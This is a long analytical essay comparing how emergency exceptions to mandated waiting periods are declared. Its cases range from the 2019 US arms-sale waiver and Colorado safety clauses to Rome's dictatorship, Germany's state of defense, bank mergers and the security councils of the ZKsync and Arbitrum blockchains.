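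About seven weeks passed between the first discussions and the declaration. If the department had sent Congress formal notice in early April, a 30-day wait would have ended in early May, about two weeks or more before Pompeo signed. The department says the final decision coincided with a rise in Iranian threat activity, so what justified an emergency in late May may not have existed in April. Outsiders can't easily check that because so much of the timeline is blacked out.

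The threat was real, but that did not make all 22 transfers in the package urgent. In mid-September 2019, missiles and drones hit the world's largest oil processing plant, in Saudi Arabia. Global output fell by 5 percent, and the US publicly blamed Iran. The package included Patriot air defense missiles for the UAE, which fit the stated danger well, but also mortar rounds, training for a presidential guard and a "transformation project" for the Saudi defense ministry. Congress had already been letting sales of air and missile defenses proceed, and its holds were mainly on weapons that the coalition might use in Yemen.

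The inspectors also checked the status of the weapons in late 2019. By June the department had issued all 13 export licenses and approved one transfer from the UAE to Jordan. The eight government-to-government sales moved much more slowly. By November, more than five months after the declaration, the Defense Department had sent out only six of the eight offers, of which foreign governments had signed three and rejected one. Most of the weapons in the package had not arrived. The department blacked out the exact number of completed deliveries and expected some deliveries to begin only in 2020 or later.

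Even if a weapon takes two years to build, signing the contract 30 days sooner can bring delivery forward by 30 days, so slow delivery alone doesn't show that the waiver was useless. But the waiver can save at most 30 days, and it saved no time on the two offers that had not gone out by November.

In its written reply, the department said that the most critical commercial deliveries took place almost immediately. It also argued that the certification was "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'" because it showed American resolve to allies and adversaries. A public show of support may well deter an attack, but by that reasoning almost any sale to an ally in a tense region would qualify as an emergency, whether or not the ally needed the weapons soon.

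The inspectors concluded that Pompeo had carried out the certification in accordance with the Act, meaning that the required documents existed and had the required contents. They declined to assess whether the Iranian threat amounted to an emergency, because the Act does not define the term and leaves the executive wide discretion. They found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the precision-guided munitions, or taken full steps to reduce it. The department disputed this, and it withheld much of the detail from Congress by redacting a classified annex. Civilian harm was the main reason for the holds, so the certification cut short the argument on a point where the department's work was incomplete.

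Congress objected after the fact. On June 20 the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers, and on July 17 the House passed three of them. President Trump vetoed the three on July 24, and the Senate failed to override him on July 29. A normal 30-day wait would probably have ended in a veto too, but in this case the department had already issued every license about a month before the House voted. Until delivery, Congress can still stop a sale by passing a law, but canceling a signed contract can damage relations with the buyer and leave the US government liable for costs.

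The inspectors interviewed 46 people for the investigation but not Pompeo, who cited his travel schedule and sent a written statement. Trump removed the Inspector General, Steve Linick, in May 2020, before his office finished the report. Linick's acting successor recused himself, and his deputy completed the work that August.

### Sales below the threshold

The inspectors also looked at transfers too small to require notice. Since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 of them to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth about $11.2 billion, or about $2.7 million each on average. The total was more than the value of the emergency package. Some transfers contained components of precision-guided munitions, the same kind of weapon that Congress was holding up in larger sales. In 2018 and 2019 a senior official told the Secretary that the department intended to approve more such transfers despite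 the holds.

All of this was legal, and the department replied that it had never matched its approvals to informal, non-binding holds. The inspectors did not find that anyone had split large sales into small ones to avoid notice, although the Stimson Center warns that the thresholds create an incentive to do so. Narrowing the emergency exception would not affect these transfers, because the delay never applied to them.

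### Legislatures that declare emergencies in their own bills

Several US states let voters challenge a new law before it takes effect. In Colorado, opponents have 90 days after the legislative session ends to collect enough signatures to force a referendum, and a law open to challenge normally does not take effect until that period ends. The state's constitution exempts laws "necessary for the immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", and the legislature claims the exemption by adding a sentence called a safety clause to the bill.

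Colorado's emergency clause needs no more votes than the bill itself, so any majority that can pass a law can also shield it from a referendum. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *Van Kleeck v. Ramer* (1916) that the legislature's declaration is conclusive. Sponsors in Colorado only need to include the clause in the bill, while New York's governor has to send a separate message to waive that state's three-day wait. Even with that extra step, about one law in ten passed that way in New York.

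The delay serves the voters, and legislators have most reason to fear a referendum on bills that many voters dislike. A safety clause is therefore most useful to its sponsors on the very bills that the referendum is meant for. The clause both lets a law take effect immediately and rules out a referendum. The legislature can use it just to rule out a referendum, since a bill with a safety clause can still set an effective date months away.

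California uses almost the same words to define an urgent law but makes the claim harder to establish. The bill must state the facts that make it urgent, and two-thirds of each house must approve the urgency section in a separate recorded vote. An urgency law also can't create a public office or grant a special privilege. Oregon's constitution forbids emergency clauses in tax laws. In all three states the legislature still certifies its own emergency. California's two-thirds rule forces the majority to persuade some of the opposition, but it also lets a minority of just over a third block a law that really is urgent.

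### Does the delayed actor deserve the decision?

The usual defense of self-certification is that the actor has better information. Presidents have intelligence reports that most members of Congress never see. But in some of the clearest emergencies on the arms-sale list, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the danger was public. Private information matters more in a case like 2019, when outsiders saw a long-running rivalry and the department reported a rising threat, but in such cases nobody else can tell whether the claim is true. The department's incomplete work on civilian casualties also suggests that it knew much more about the dangers of waiting than about the dangers of going ahead, which objectors in Congress had been pointing out. Colorado's legislators have an even weaker claim to special knowledge, since voters can read a bill and judge its urgency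 for themselves.

Speed is a better argument for self-certification, because no outside body can decide faster than the actor. In August 1990, with Iraqi troops in Kuwait, even a few days might have mattered. But the 2019 certification took about seven weeks to prepare, long enough for almost any outside body to consider it. When the goods won't move for months, the time needed for outside review matters very little.

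Defenders also say that the president answers for the decision in public. The law does require a named official to put reasons in writing, which made the 2019 investigation possible. But the consequences were slight. Vetoes blocked Congress's resolutions, the inspectors did not address the central question, and Pompeo kept his job. The expected penalty for a false claim, K in the earlier model, was therefore close to zero, and in that model an actor facing no penalty always skips the delay.

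For 45 years presidents used the waiver only three times, and even now many sales go through the normal notice. They were probably restrained by a mixture of custom, a wish to stay on good terms with the committees, and the embarrassment of declaring an emergency that nobody believed in. This record is the best evidence for self-certification, since it shows that the design can work for decades without any formal penalty. But the restraint depended on each administration expecting trouble if it broke with custom. After 2019 it was plain that there would be little trouble, and later administrations of both parties used the waiver more often.

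Self-certification has the clear advantage of speed. None of the disputes over the waiver concerns a weapon that arrived too late because the president felt bound to wait. If someone else must approve the exception, weapons will sometimes arrive too late. Giroti favors requiring Congress to approve certain sales by vote, as two bills proposed in 2021 would have done. This requirement would reverse the present default and give up much of that speed.

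A smaller change would leave the declaration with the president but limit it to equipment that can ship before the normal wait ends. Nobody would have to define an emergency, and a delivery date is much easier to check than a threat. If Meeks's count is right, one of the dozen cases in the March 2026 package would have qualified, and the other eleven would have gone to Congress for 30 days. This would add up to a month to the wait for weapons that take years to build. The same test in Colorado would deny a safety clause to any law that takes effect after the 90 days end.

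## A separate body declares the emergency

If the arms-sale waiver covered only weapons that can ship at once, the president would still decide when to use it. A more thorough change would let the delayed actor only request the exception and leave the decision to another body, such as a parliament or a blockchain protocol's security council. On the earlier figures, asking another body usually does less harm than acting alone, provided that body is impartial and answers before much of the loss has happened. Many such bodies fail one of those conditions. Some gain as much from a declared emergency as the actor requesting it, and others lose so much by declaring one that they refuse when they shouldn't.

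### How Rome appointed a dictator

The Roman Republic divided supreme power between two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. This guarded against tyranny but could paralyze the state in a war. In a grave crisis the Romans therefore appointed a dictator, a single commander whose decisions no other official could veto. They did so 88 times between 501 and 202 BC, including 12 times while Hannibal was campaigning in Italy, according to van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*.

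In the surviving accounts, the senate usually called for a dictator, and a consul then named one, alone and at night. It is unclear how free the consul was to ignore the senate. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's 2022 review of Mark Wilson's book *Dictator*, ancient writers seldom report how much weight the senate, popular opinion and the consul's own judgment carried.

A consul lost power by naming a dictator, who outranked him, so he had little reason to invent an emergency and some reason to deny a real one. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* describes a war in 431 BC in which the two consuls, who agreed on nothing else, together blocked the senate's call for a dictator while the news grew worse. A senior senator appealed to the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, and the consuls gave in when the tribunes threatened them with prison. According to a note in Roberts's 1912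 translation, the threat was illegal, but resistance was futile because the senate and people both supported it.

Personal feuds also interfered with naming a dictator. Livy tells how the senate once had to send a deputation to the consul Fabius because he disliked the obvious candidate. Fabius named the man anyway. During the war with Hannibal, according to Plutarch's *Life of Marcellus*, one consul sailed off to Sicily by night to avoid naming the man others wanted. The people chose that man themselves, and the other consul confirmed him.

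Livy wrote centuries after most of these events, and van den Berge warns that Livy meant his stories as examples of good and bad conduct. They are better evidence of how Romans thought the system should work than of what happened. But the problem they describe is plausible. Someone who loses by declaring an emergency will declare few false emergencies but leave more real ones undeclared. The Romans overcame a consul's refusal by pressuring him, which took time.

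### The six-month limit

Later writers admired the Roman dictatorship mainly for its legal limits. Machiavelli praised it in the sixteenth century, and in 1948 the political scientist Clinton Rossiter called it "the most unique and successful constitutional emergency institution in all recorded history". According to the standard account of the limits, by the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, a dictator had to leave office when the consul who had named him did, or after six months if that came first.

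The ancient evidence for the six-month rule is weak. The Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde, whose work van den Berge summarizes, found that six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed in office significantly longer, and that no surviving source mentions a dispute about their doing so. Wilson thinks a six-month limit may have bound the first dictators but fell into disuse, because those dictators set the custom of resigning as soon as they finished the job. In the 66 cases Wilson examined, only one dictator tried to stay on after completing his task.

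A Roman dictator could also alter the constitution, contrary to what some believe. Nomi Claire Lazar, who calls the office "widely cited but ill understood" in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009), identified seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government.

Van den Berge credits the dictators' restraint mainly to *fides*, a duty of good faith that Romans treated as religious and moral as well as legal. Wilson points to the dictator's isolation, since until the first century BC he could not usually count on an army loyal to him personally. Sulla could count on one, and he had himself appointed in 82 BC, after the office had gone unused for 120 years. Julius Caesar later held it four times, the last with no end date. Having someone else appoint the dictator protected Rome only while the dictator could not coerce those who appointed him.

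The idealized version still influences constitutional advice. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) recommends a fixed time limit on states of emergency and cites the Roman Republic as a precedent. A time limit may well be a good idea, but Rome's experience better supports ending emergency powers when the task is done.

### Germany's state of defense

Under Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution, the president could take emergency measures on his own judgment, and in February 1933 President Hindenburg used it to suspend civil liberties. The present constitution, the Basic Law, separates the government from the declaration much more strictly. Article 115a, which West Germany added in 1968, covers a "state of defense", in which an armed attack on German territory has begun or is imminent.

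Germany's federal government must ask the Bundestag, the elected chamber, to declare a state of defense. The declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of all members. In today's chamber of 630, that means at least 316 votes, and 420 if everyone votes. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent. The declaration transfers command of the armed forces from the defense minister to the chancellor, whose government requested it, but it normally needs votes from opposition members, who gain nothing for themselves by agreeing.

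The two-thirds rule lets just over a third of those voting block a declaration. An attack might also keep the Bundestag from meeting, and Article 115a provides two fallbacks for that case. If the matter cannot wait and the Bundestag cannot convene in time or muster a quorum, a Joint Committee of 48 members decides, also by a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of the committee's members come from the Bundestag and one-third from the Bundesrat, and those from the Bundestag may not belong to the government. If an attack is already under way and the authorities cannot decide at once, the law treats the emergency as declared from the moment the attack began.

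Germany's last fallback is close to a fully automatic trigger, but the federal president must still announce when the attack began. It works without a prior vote only because an invasion is much easier to recognize than an "imminent" threat, which always needs a vote. Under a fully automatic rule, an emergency would begin by itself, for example after an earthquake above a certain magnitude. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2015 draft of *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* mentions this idea but says they knew of no constitution with such a rule.

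The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end a state of defense at any time and must do so once the conditions no longer hold. Germany has never declared one, so nobody knows whether the procedure would be quick enough, or whether opposition members would resist a false alarm. South Korea uses the opposite order, in which the president declares and parliament votes afterward, and it was tested in December 2024.

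### Waiting periods after bank mergers

US banking law applies an independent trigger to a mandated delay. Under the Bank Merger Act, two banks must normally wait 30 days after their federal regulator approves their merger before completing it. The wait gives the Department of Justice time to sue if it thinks the merger would harm competition. A suit filed in time suspends the approval unless the court orders otherwise. If the department does not sue in that period, it loses the right to challenge the merger under nearly all antitrust law.

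The regulator, not the banks, can shorten the wait by making one of two findings. Either finding also reduces the time the Attorney General has to report on competition before the approval.

| Regulator's finding | Time for the Attorney General's report | Wait after approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No emergency | 30 days | 30 days, or as few as 15 if the Attorney General has no objection on competition and agrees |
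| An emergency requires expeditious action | 10 days | 5 days |
| The regulator must act immediately to prevent a bank's probable failure | No report needed | None |

The finding of probable failure is much narrower than the president's statement that "an emergency exists". It concerns one bank, whose books the regulator's examiners already inspect, so the regulator knows most of what the delayed actor knows. The regulator can also act quickly. When First Republic Bank collapsed in 2023, regulators closed it early on Monday, May 1, and its 84 offices reopened the same day as branches of JPMorgan Chase. A run can empty a bank in a day or two, so even the five-day wait would be too long.

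Skipping the delay also does less harm when the finding is correct, since a bank about to fail will soon stop competing whether or not a rival buys it. The harm is greatest when the regulator is wrong, because a sound competitor disappears and the Department of Justice has no time to object.

The regulator is not wholly impartial, however. Bank failures embarrass it and can drain the deposit insurance fund. The wait also exists partly so that the Department of Justice can contest the regulator's approval. The emergency declaration is independent of the banks, but it lets the regulator exempt its own approval from challenge, which is closer to self-certification.

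The 15-day option avoids that conflict because the wait can be shortened only if the Attorney General agrees. The delay protects the Attorney General, whose department would bring the suit, so the Attorney General has the least reason to give up the delay carelessly. But the Attorney General's consent cannot shorten the wait to less than 15 days, and the law does not require that consent when a bank is failing.

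### Independence in form only

In New York, the governor also decides from outside the legislature whether a bill can skip its three-day wait, but the required messages of necessity have been a weak check. Opponents of laws passed this way have asked the courts to enforce the requirement that the governor state facts. In *Maybee v. State* (2005), a cigarette seller challenged a law restricting cigarette sales, arguing that the governor's message had not shown any need for haste. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that judges may not review whether the facts in a message are sufficient. The constitution requires facts that, in the governor's opinion, necessitate a vote, and a judge who weighed them would be replacing that opinion with the court's.

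That is a natural reading of the text, and a ruling the other way would have cast doubt on many laws that people had relied on for years. But this reading leaves no outside check on the governor's judgment. The arms-sale inspectors reached a similar dead end.

The governor's formal separation from the legislature matters less than what the governor would lose by agreeing. A Roman consul gave up his supremacy by naming a dictator. German opposition members who agreed would hand wartime command to a political rival. When the Attorney General agrees to a shorter bank-merger wait, the Department of Justice gives up time to prepare a lawsuit. A New York governor who signs a message of necessity gives up almost nothing and often gets a bill the governor helped negotiate. The power to refuse also lets a governor ask for changes to a bill in return for letting it move quickly.

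### Who declares, across many constitutions

Constitutions seldom let the legislature declare an emergency. The Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011) covers 522 constitutions, past and present, that mention emergencies. The head of state makes the declaration in 67 percent of them, and one or both chambers of the legislature in about 14 percent. The share that lets parliament declare fell from about a quarter in the nineteenth century to about 8 percent in 2000. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* cites a different dataset, in which the share rose from 4.2 percent of countries in 1979 to 10 percent in 2010.

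Bjørnskov and Voigt built an Index of Emergency Powers to compare such provisions. The index is the average of six elements, each scored from 0 (tight limits) to 1 (no effective limits).

| Element | Tight limits | Loose limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | The legislature or a court declares | The government declares |
| Approval | The legislature or a court must approve | Nobody needs to approve |
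| Conditions | Only war and natural disaster count | "Internal security" or "general danger" counts |
| Parliament | The government cannot dissolve it | The government can dissolve it |
| Rights | The government can suspend none | The government can suspend all |
| Media and property | Neither censorship nor seizure without due compensation | The government can censor or seize |

The first three elements measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the last three measure what it gains by doing so. Bjørnskov and Voigt call the two halves the cost and benefit indices, which is confusing because a high score on the cost index means that declaring an emergency is easy.

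Bjørnskov and Voigt weight the elements of their index equally for convenience, arguing that no accepted theory ranks them. Moving the declaration from the government to parliament lowers a constitution's total by one-sixth, or about 0.17, and so does forbidding the government to dissolve parliament. Few people would consider those two changes equally important in every country. The index also leaves out time limits and later review by courts. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31.

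Bjørnskov and Voigt also sorted 351 constitutions into six groups by their similarity on these elements. The largest group has 94 constitutions, and its most distinctive feature is that threats to internal security can justify an emergency. The "strong legislature" group, whose 53 constitutions include West Germany's, has an average declaration score of 0.07, compared with more than 0.9 in four of the other five groups. Its average total is also the lowest, at 0.23. The highest, 0.49, belongs to a group of constitutions that make it easy to suspend rights, including France's of 1958.

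Hungary's 2011 constitution is also in the strong-legislature group, but its total is 0.71, about three times the group's average. A constitution can give parliament a large role in declaring emergencies and still give the government sweeping powers once an emergency begins.

### Do governments declare more often when it is easier?

How much the rules on declaring an emergency matter seems to depend on the kind of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that governments that could declare one more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not during political turmoil. The rules therefore seem to make the least difference during political turmoil, when a self-serving declaration is most dangerous. They also found that large natural disasters were more likely to lead to a declared emergency where the constitution gave the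 legislature more power, which is some evidence against the fear that parliaments fail to act in a real crisis.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a cleaner comparison because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2021 analysis found that the extra powers a government would gain strongly predicted whether it declared one, but how easily it could do so did not. For democracies alone, the estimate for ease of declaring is positive but too imprecise to rely on.

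Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like power-maximizers and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their results don't support the second claim, since governments became significantly more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. The first claim also doesn't fit democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79 percent of which declared an emergency whether the constitution offered them many extra powers or few. In comparable autocracies, the share rose from 18 percent with few extra powers to 57 percent with many.

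Decree powers also let governments get around the emergency rules. Among democracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers, 41 percent declared an emergency if the government had strong decree powers, compared with 79 percent if it had weak ones. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without involving parliament. Counting declarations therefore understates how often governments used exceptional powers, just as counting arms-sale waivers misses transfers below the notice threshold.

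Requiring another body's approval does not guarantee that governments follow the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This may be partly because each extra requirement is one more that a government can break. But that makes it hard to explain why Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that looser emergency provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful behavior during the pandemic. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules in the earlier study's data, while democracies were substantially more likely to have unlawful emergencies during the pandemic.

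### What the correlations can show

These studies can show that constitutional text and government behavior are correlated, but they are weak evidence that changing the text would change the behavior. Countries choose their constitutions, and the reasons for their choices may also affect how often they declare emergencies. The 2015 draft found that emergency provisions gave the executive less power where members of parliament had dominated the drafting, and more power in countries with a recent history of coups. A country with a strong parliament may therefore write strict rules and also restrain its government in other ways. Comparing countries during the pandemic holds the threat roughly constant, but it does not remove this problem.

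The ease score combines three elements, so a correlation with it cannot isolate the effect of who declares the emergency. A constitution that lets the president declare alone, but only in wartime, can get the same score as one that requires parliament to make the declaration but allows it on vague grounds. Parliament declares in only a small sample of countries, so any estimate of that effect is uncertain.

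Counting declarations does not show how many were mistakes. Suppose one country declares ten emergencies after floods and a similar country with a stricter rule declares five. The first country may have declared five emergencies needlessly, or the second may have missed five real ones. Finding out would require judging, for each flood, whether ordinary powers would have been enough.

In earlier work that their 2021 paper summarizes, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, even after accounting for the number of people affected. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since badly governed countries may both concentrate power and handle disasters poorly. But the result does not support the usual justification for such powers, that they save lives.

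## Councils and measured triggers in blockchain protocols

Blockchain protocols leave a better record of their emergencies than most governments do. Every emergency action is a public, time-stamped transaction, the code sets how many people must sign it, and the signers usually publish their reasons. A few protocols come close to the fully automatic trigger that Bjørnskov and Voigt could not find in any constitution.

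### How ZKsync changes its code

ZKsync is a rollup whose contracts on Ethereum hold users' deposits, so anyone who can change those contracts can in effect take the money. Most changes begin with a vote by holders of ZKsync's token, and ZKsync's *Schedule 3* sets out the steps that follow. For three days, five members of a group called the Guardians can veto the change, and any two Guardians can extend this period to seven days. The Security Council, which consists mostly of firms that audit code, then has up to 30 days to approve the change. Once it approves, a timelock holds the change for another 24 hours before it can run. If the council does not approve the change, the Guardians can approve it instead, but it then has to wait until the 30 days are over.

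The council rarely needs that long. The ZKsync Security Council (2025) reported that its approvals took under 36 hours on average in its first 14 months. Including a week for voting, a routine change takes about two weeks.

An emergency upgrade skips all of these steps. The contract that carries out upgrades will run one immediately if the council, the Guardians and the ZKsync Foundation all sign it. OpenZeppelin (2024), an auditing firm that also sits on the council, noted that such an upgrade has the same structure as an ordinary proposal but goes straight to execution. The contract checks the signatures but cannot check whether there is an emergency.

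The council can also take a holding action, which is to freeze the protocol without changing it.

| Action | Who must sign | Effect | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft freeze | 3 of 8 council members | Stops the contracts | 12 hours |
| Hard freeze | 6 of 8 council members | Stops the contracts | 7 days |
| Emergency upgrade | 6 of 8 council members, 5 of 8 Guardians and 3 foundation signers | Changes the code at once | Permanent |

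ZKsync's *Schedule 2* still lists nine signers as the council's threshold for an emergency upgrade, which was correct when the council had 12 members. Token holders approved a smaller council in a vote that ended on April 30, 2026. The ZKsync Security Council (2026) had proposed removing the four members who were individuals and keeping the eight that were firms, partly because banks that might use ZKsync's technology preferred firms. The threshold is still 75 percent. In 2025 the firms had to respond to an alert within an hour, but the 2026 terms allow six hours.

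The council alone can freeze ZKsync for at most seven and a half days. After one soft freeze and one hard freeze, it cannot freeze the protocol again until an emergency upgrade has gone through, and anyone can lift a freeze once it expires. But an emergency upgrade need not do anything except permit another freeze, so the three groups together could keep the protocol frozen indefinitely by all signing again about once a week.

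### Emergency upgrades without an attack

In March 2025 the ZKsync Security Council used the emergency path when, in its own words, there was "no live emergency". Token holders had approved an upgrade to ZKsync's governance contracts, but the new contract still had to accept ownership in a second step. The council's *Notice of Planned Emergency Upgrade* described that step as an ideal opportunity to test the emergency function on the live network.

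The test was useful because three groups of signers have to cooperate at short notice to use this path, and an untried fast path may fail when people need it. The test also did little or no harm, because the step completed a change that had already passed a vote and the council published a description of the calls it would make.

ZKsync's written rules describe an emergency upgrade as a response to a security threat, but there was no threat behind this drill. The contract accepted the upgrade anyway, as it would accept any upgrade with enough valid signatures, so only the signers' judgement confines the emergency path to emergencies. The signers could have tested the path without stretching the rule by signing an upgrade that changed nothing, or asked token holders to approve the drill along with the original proposal.

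The council used the path twice more in 2025. In May a flaw left one batch of transactions on a related chain, Abstract, without a proof that Ethereum would accept, which held up withdrawals. All three groups approved the repair. In August Matter Labs, the company that develops ZKsync, learned of a bug that could have let someone forge a proof. ZKsync's *Incident Report* (2025) explains that three council members could have frozen the protocol at any time, but that the first assessment showed a freeze was unnecessary. Matter Labs had stopped producing proofs, so results took longer to become final, and the repair went out as an emergency upgrade on August 1.

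The path was used more regularly in 2026. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five upgrades, signed on January 23, February 5, July 24, August 8 and August 15. All five fixed flaws in the proof system or the code around it, and the council had no evidence that anyone was exploiting those flaws.

The council has a good reason to skip the vote. An ordinary upgrade's code and purpose must be published before it runs. If the upgrade repairs a flaw, thieves can use the notice to find it, and the vote and the timelock then give them about two weeks to exploit it. In the terms of the earlier model, the loss from waiting (L) is large even though nobody is attacking, because the announcement may start an attack.

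But that reasoning applies to almost any serious security repair, so a path meant for rare crises can become the usual way to fix bugs. In August 2026 the council asked token holders to rename the emergency upgrade an "instant upgrade" and to classify each one as either a preventive patch or a response to an active incident. The ZKsync Security Council's *[GAP-5] Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026) explained that engineers increasingly find flaws before attackers do, in part with AI tools. Token holders agreed almost unanimously.

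The new labels are more accurate, since all five upgrades in 2026 were preventive. The proposal also limits the fast path to cases where the normal process would materially increase risk, a test that the March 2025 drill would have failed. But the signers still apply that test themselves. The council has decided not to publish technical reports on the five repairs because it believes further detail would create risk. Users can read a short description of each repair, but they have little basis for judging whether it had to skip the vote.

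### Arbitrum's council

Arbitrum, another rollup, gives its emergency power to a single council of 12, elected by token holders six at a time. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets any nine members upgrade the software or take "other required actions with no delay". An ordinary software change takes at least 42 days, including waits of eight days on Arbitrum and three on Ethereum that give people who object time to withdraw their money.

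The constitution allows emergency action only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could significantly compromise a chain's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Signatures from the same nine members are also enough to approve routine upgrades, which skip the public vote but still wait about 18 days in all. The members' own reading of "true security emergency" therefore determines which path they take.

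After an emergency action, the council must publish a full report explaining what it did and why that was justified. The constitution sets no deadline beyond "an appropriate time" after the emergency and names nobody to assess the report, although token holders can vote to reduce or abolish the emergency power.

Up to October 2025 the council had used its emergency power only twice, according to *Security Council Elections 101*. In September 2024 it closed two vulnerabilities that could have stopped ordinary users from transacting. In October 2025 it repaired a bug that had appeared on a test network, finishing about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation raised the alarm.

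The Arbitrum Security Council acted at least three more times in 2026. In April, thieves stole $292 million from KelpDAO, a protocol that runs on several networks, and left about $71 million of it in ether at an address on Arbitrum. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how it froze that ether. In a single step, the council replaced the Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version that could issue a transaction in someone else's name, used that version to move the ether to an address that only a further governance decision can empty, and restored the original contract.

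Arbitrum's own software had no fault, so the situation did not match the constitution's example of an emergency, although the words "such as" leave room for others. The case for speed was strong, because the thieves could have moved the money at any moment and a vote would have taken weeks. Most commenters on Arbitrum's forum approved, but several wanted published criteria for using the power again, since the method works on anyone's funds. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, calls the decision surprising and perhaps controversial.

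The council let token holders decide who should receive the ether, and in early May about 91 percent of votes cast favored giving it to a recovery fund. By then a court had restricted any transfer. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that the order concerned creditors who hold old judgments related to North Korea. A temporary hold is supposed to keep all options open until others decide, but this one also let creditors pursue money they could never have collected from the thieves.

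On October 30 the council did the same with ether and tokens stolen from the exchange Binance. Binance asked token holders to return the assets and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. It also offered the council's members unlimited compensation for any legal liability. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that the vote had reached quorum by early December. The exception has widened without an amendment to the constitution, since the council's first two emergencies concerned Arbitrum's own software and two of the three known ones in 2026 concerned stolen property.

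The third action in 2026 repaired the timelock itself. Approved upgrades reach the timelock through a bridge between Arbitrum and Ethereum, which needs special permission to deliver them. In May the council learned that anyone could send a message that would make the bridge give up this permission, which would have prevented token holders from carrying out software changes. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) records that the repair took effect about 66 hours after the alert.

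This was a mild emergency. No user funds were at risk, such a message would have waited seven days in a queue, and the council could have restored the permission afterwards. But the council's slower path takes about 18 days and would have drawn attention to the flaw. The repair blocks only one specific message, so skipping the delay could do little harm.

### When signers make the same mistake

Requiring nine signatures protects users from a few careless or dishonest signers, but it protects them less if the signers tend to make the same mistakes.

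Suppose someone presents a false emergency to a council of 12 and each member has a 0.3 probability of believing it. If the members judge independently, the probability that at least nine are fooled is

Σ (k = 9 to 12) C(12, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(12 − k) ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.17 percent, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from 12. Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases a single deception fools all 12 at once. The council then approves a false emergency at least 10 percent of the time, roughly 60 times as often. Even a shared deception that worked only once in 600 attempts would do as much damage as all the separate mistakes together.

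The table applies the same reasoning to ZKsync's current rules. The last column assumes that each signer has a 10 percent chance of failing to sign in a real emergency, because they have doubts or can't be reached. The row for joint approval assumes that the foundation always signs.

| Rule | False emergency approved, separate mistakes | Same, with a shared deception 10% of the time | Real emergency blocked |
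| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 12 | 0.17% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| 6 of 8 council and 5 of 8 Guardians | 0.07% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| 3 of 8 (soft freeze) | 45% | 50% | 0.002% |

Cutting the council from 12 to eight while keeping the 75 percent threshold made both errors more likely under these assumptions. The Guardians more than offset the extra false approvals if their mistakes are independent of the council's, but they hardly help against a deception that reaches both groups.

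Nearly half of all false alarms would trigger a soft freeze. But a false freeze delays users by only 12 hours, and the chance that too few signers respond to a real emergency is tiny. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for freezing and a high one for changing the code. Buterin has proposed going further by letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two, which would give the others time to gather enough signatures for a repair.

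Signers could realistically make the same mistake, because they get much of their information from the same places. ZKsync's signing groups use one website, GovAuth, to approve upgrades, and anyone who took it over could show every signer a harmless description of a harmful change. At Arbitrum, the foundation alerted the council in September 2024, October 2025 and May 2026. In April 2026 Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction that the council then checked and signed.

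Both councils take steps to check what they receive. ZKsync's members check the code of upgrades with tools they developed themselves, and the council has recommended a way to sign without the website. It also bought its own monitoring service, so it no longer depends on Matter Labs' system for detecting attacks.

A few independent checkers are not enough, though. Suppose a council of 12 needs nine signatures to act, and a deception fools every member who relies on the common source. Members who check elsewhere each still have a 30 percent chance of believing it. With four independent checkers, the other eight members sign and only one more signature is needed, so the false emergency succeeds 76 percent of the time. With six independent checkers it succeeds 26 percent of the time, and with eight only 6 percent. Independent checking therefore has to be the normal practice of most members.

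### Triggers that software can check

With a measured trigger, the emergency path opens only when the software detects a fault, so fooling the signers is not enough to open it. *The Stages Framework*, published by L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, requires such a trigger for its highest rating, Stage 2. At Stage 0, a few people or companies can control the rollup. Stage 1 requires a council of at least eight members, and 75 percent of them must agree to overrule the software. At Stage 2, users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, and the council may step in only for faults that can be proved on the chain. Upgrades that respond to such a fault can skip the 30 days.

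Software can prove a fault when it receives two contradictory answers. Proof systems come in two types. An optimistic system accepts a result unless someone proves it wrong within a challenge period of about a week, while a zero-knowledge system requires a mathematical proof that the result follows from the transactions. If a rollup runs both and they accept different results for the same transactions, at least one contains a bug, and a contract can establish this without human judgment.

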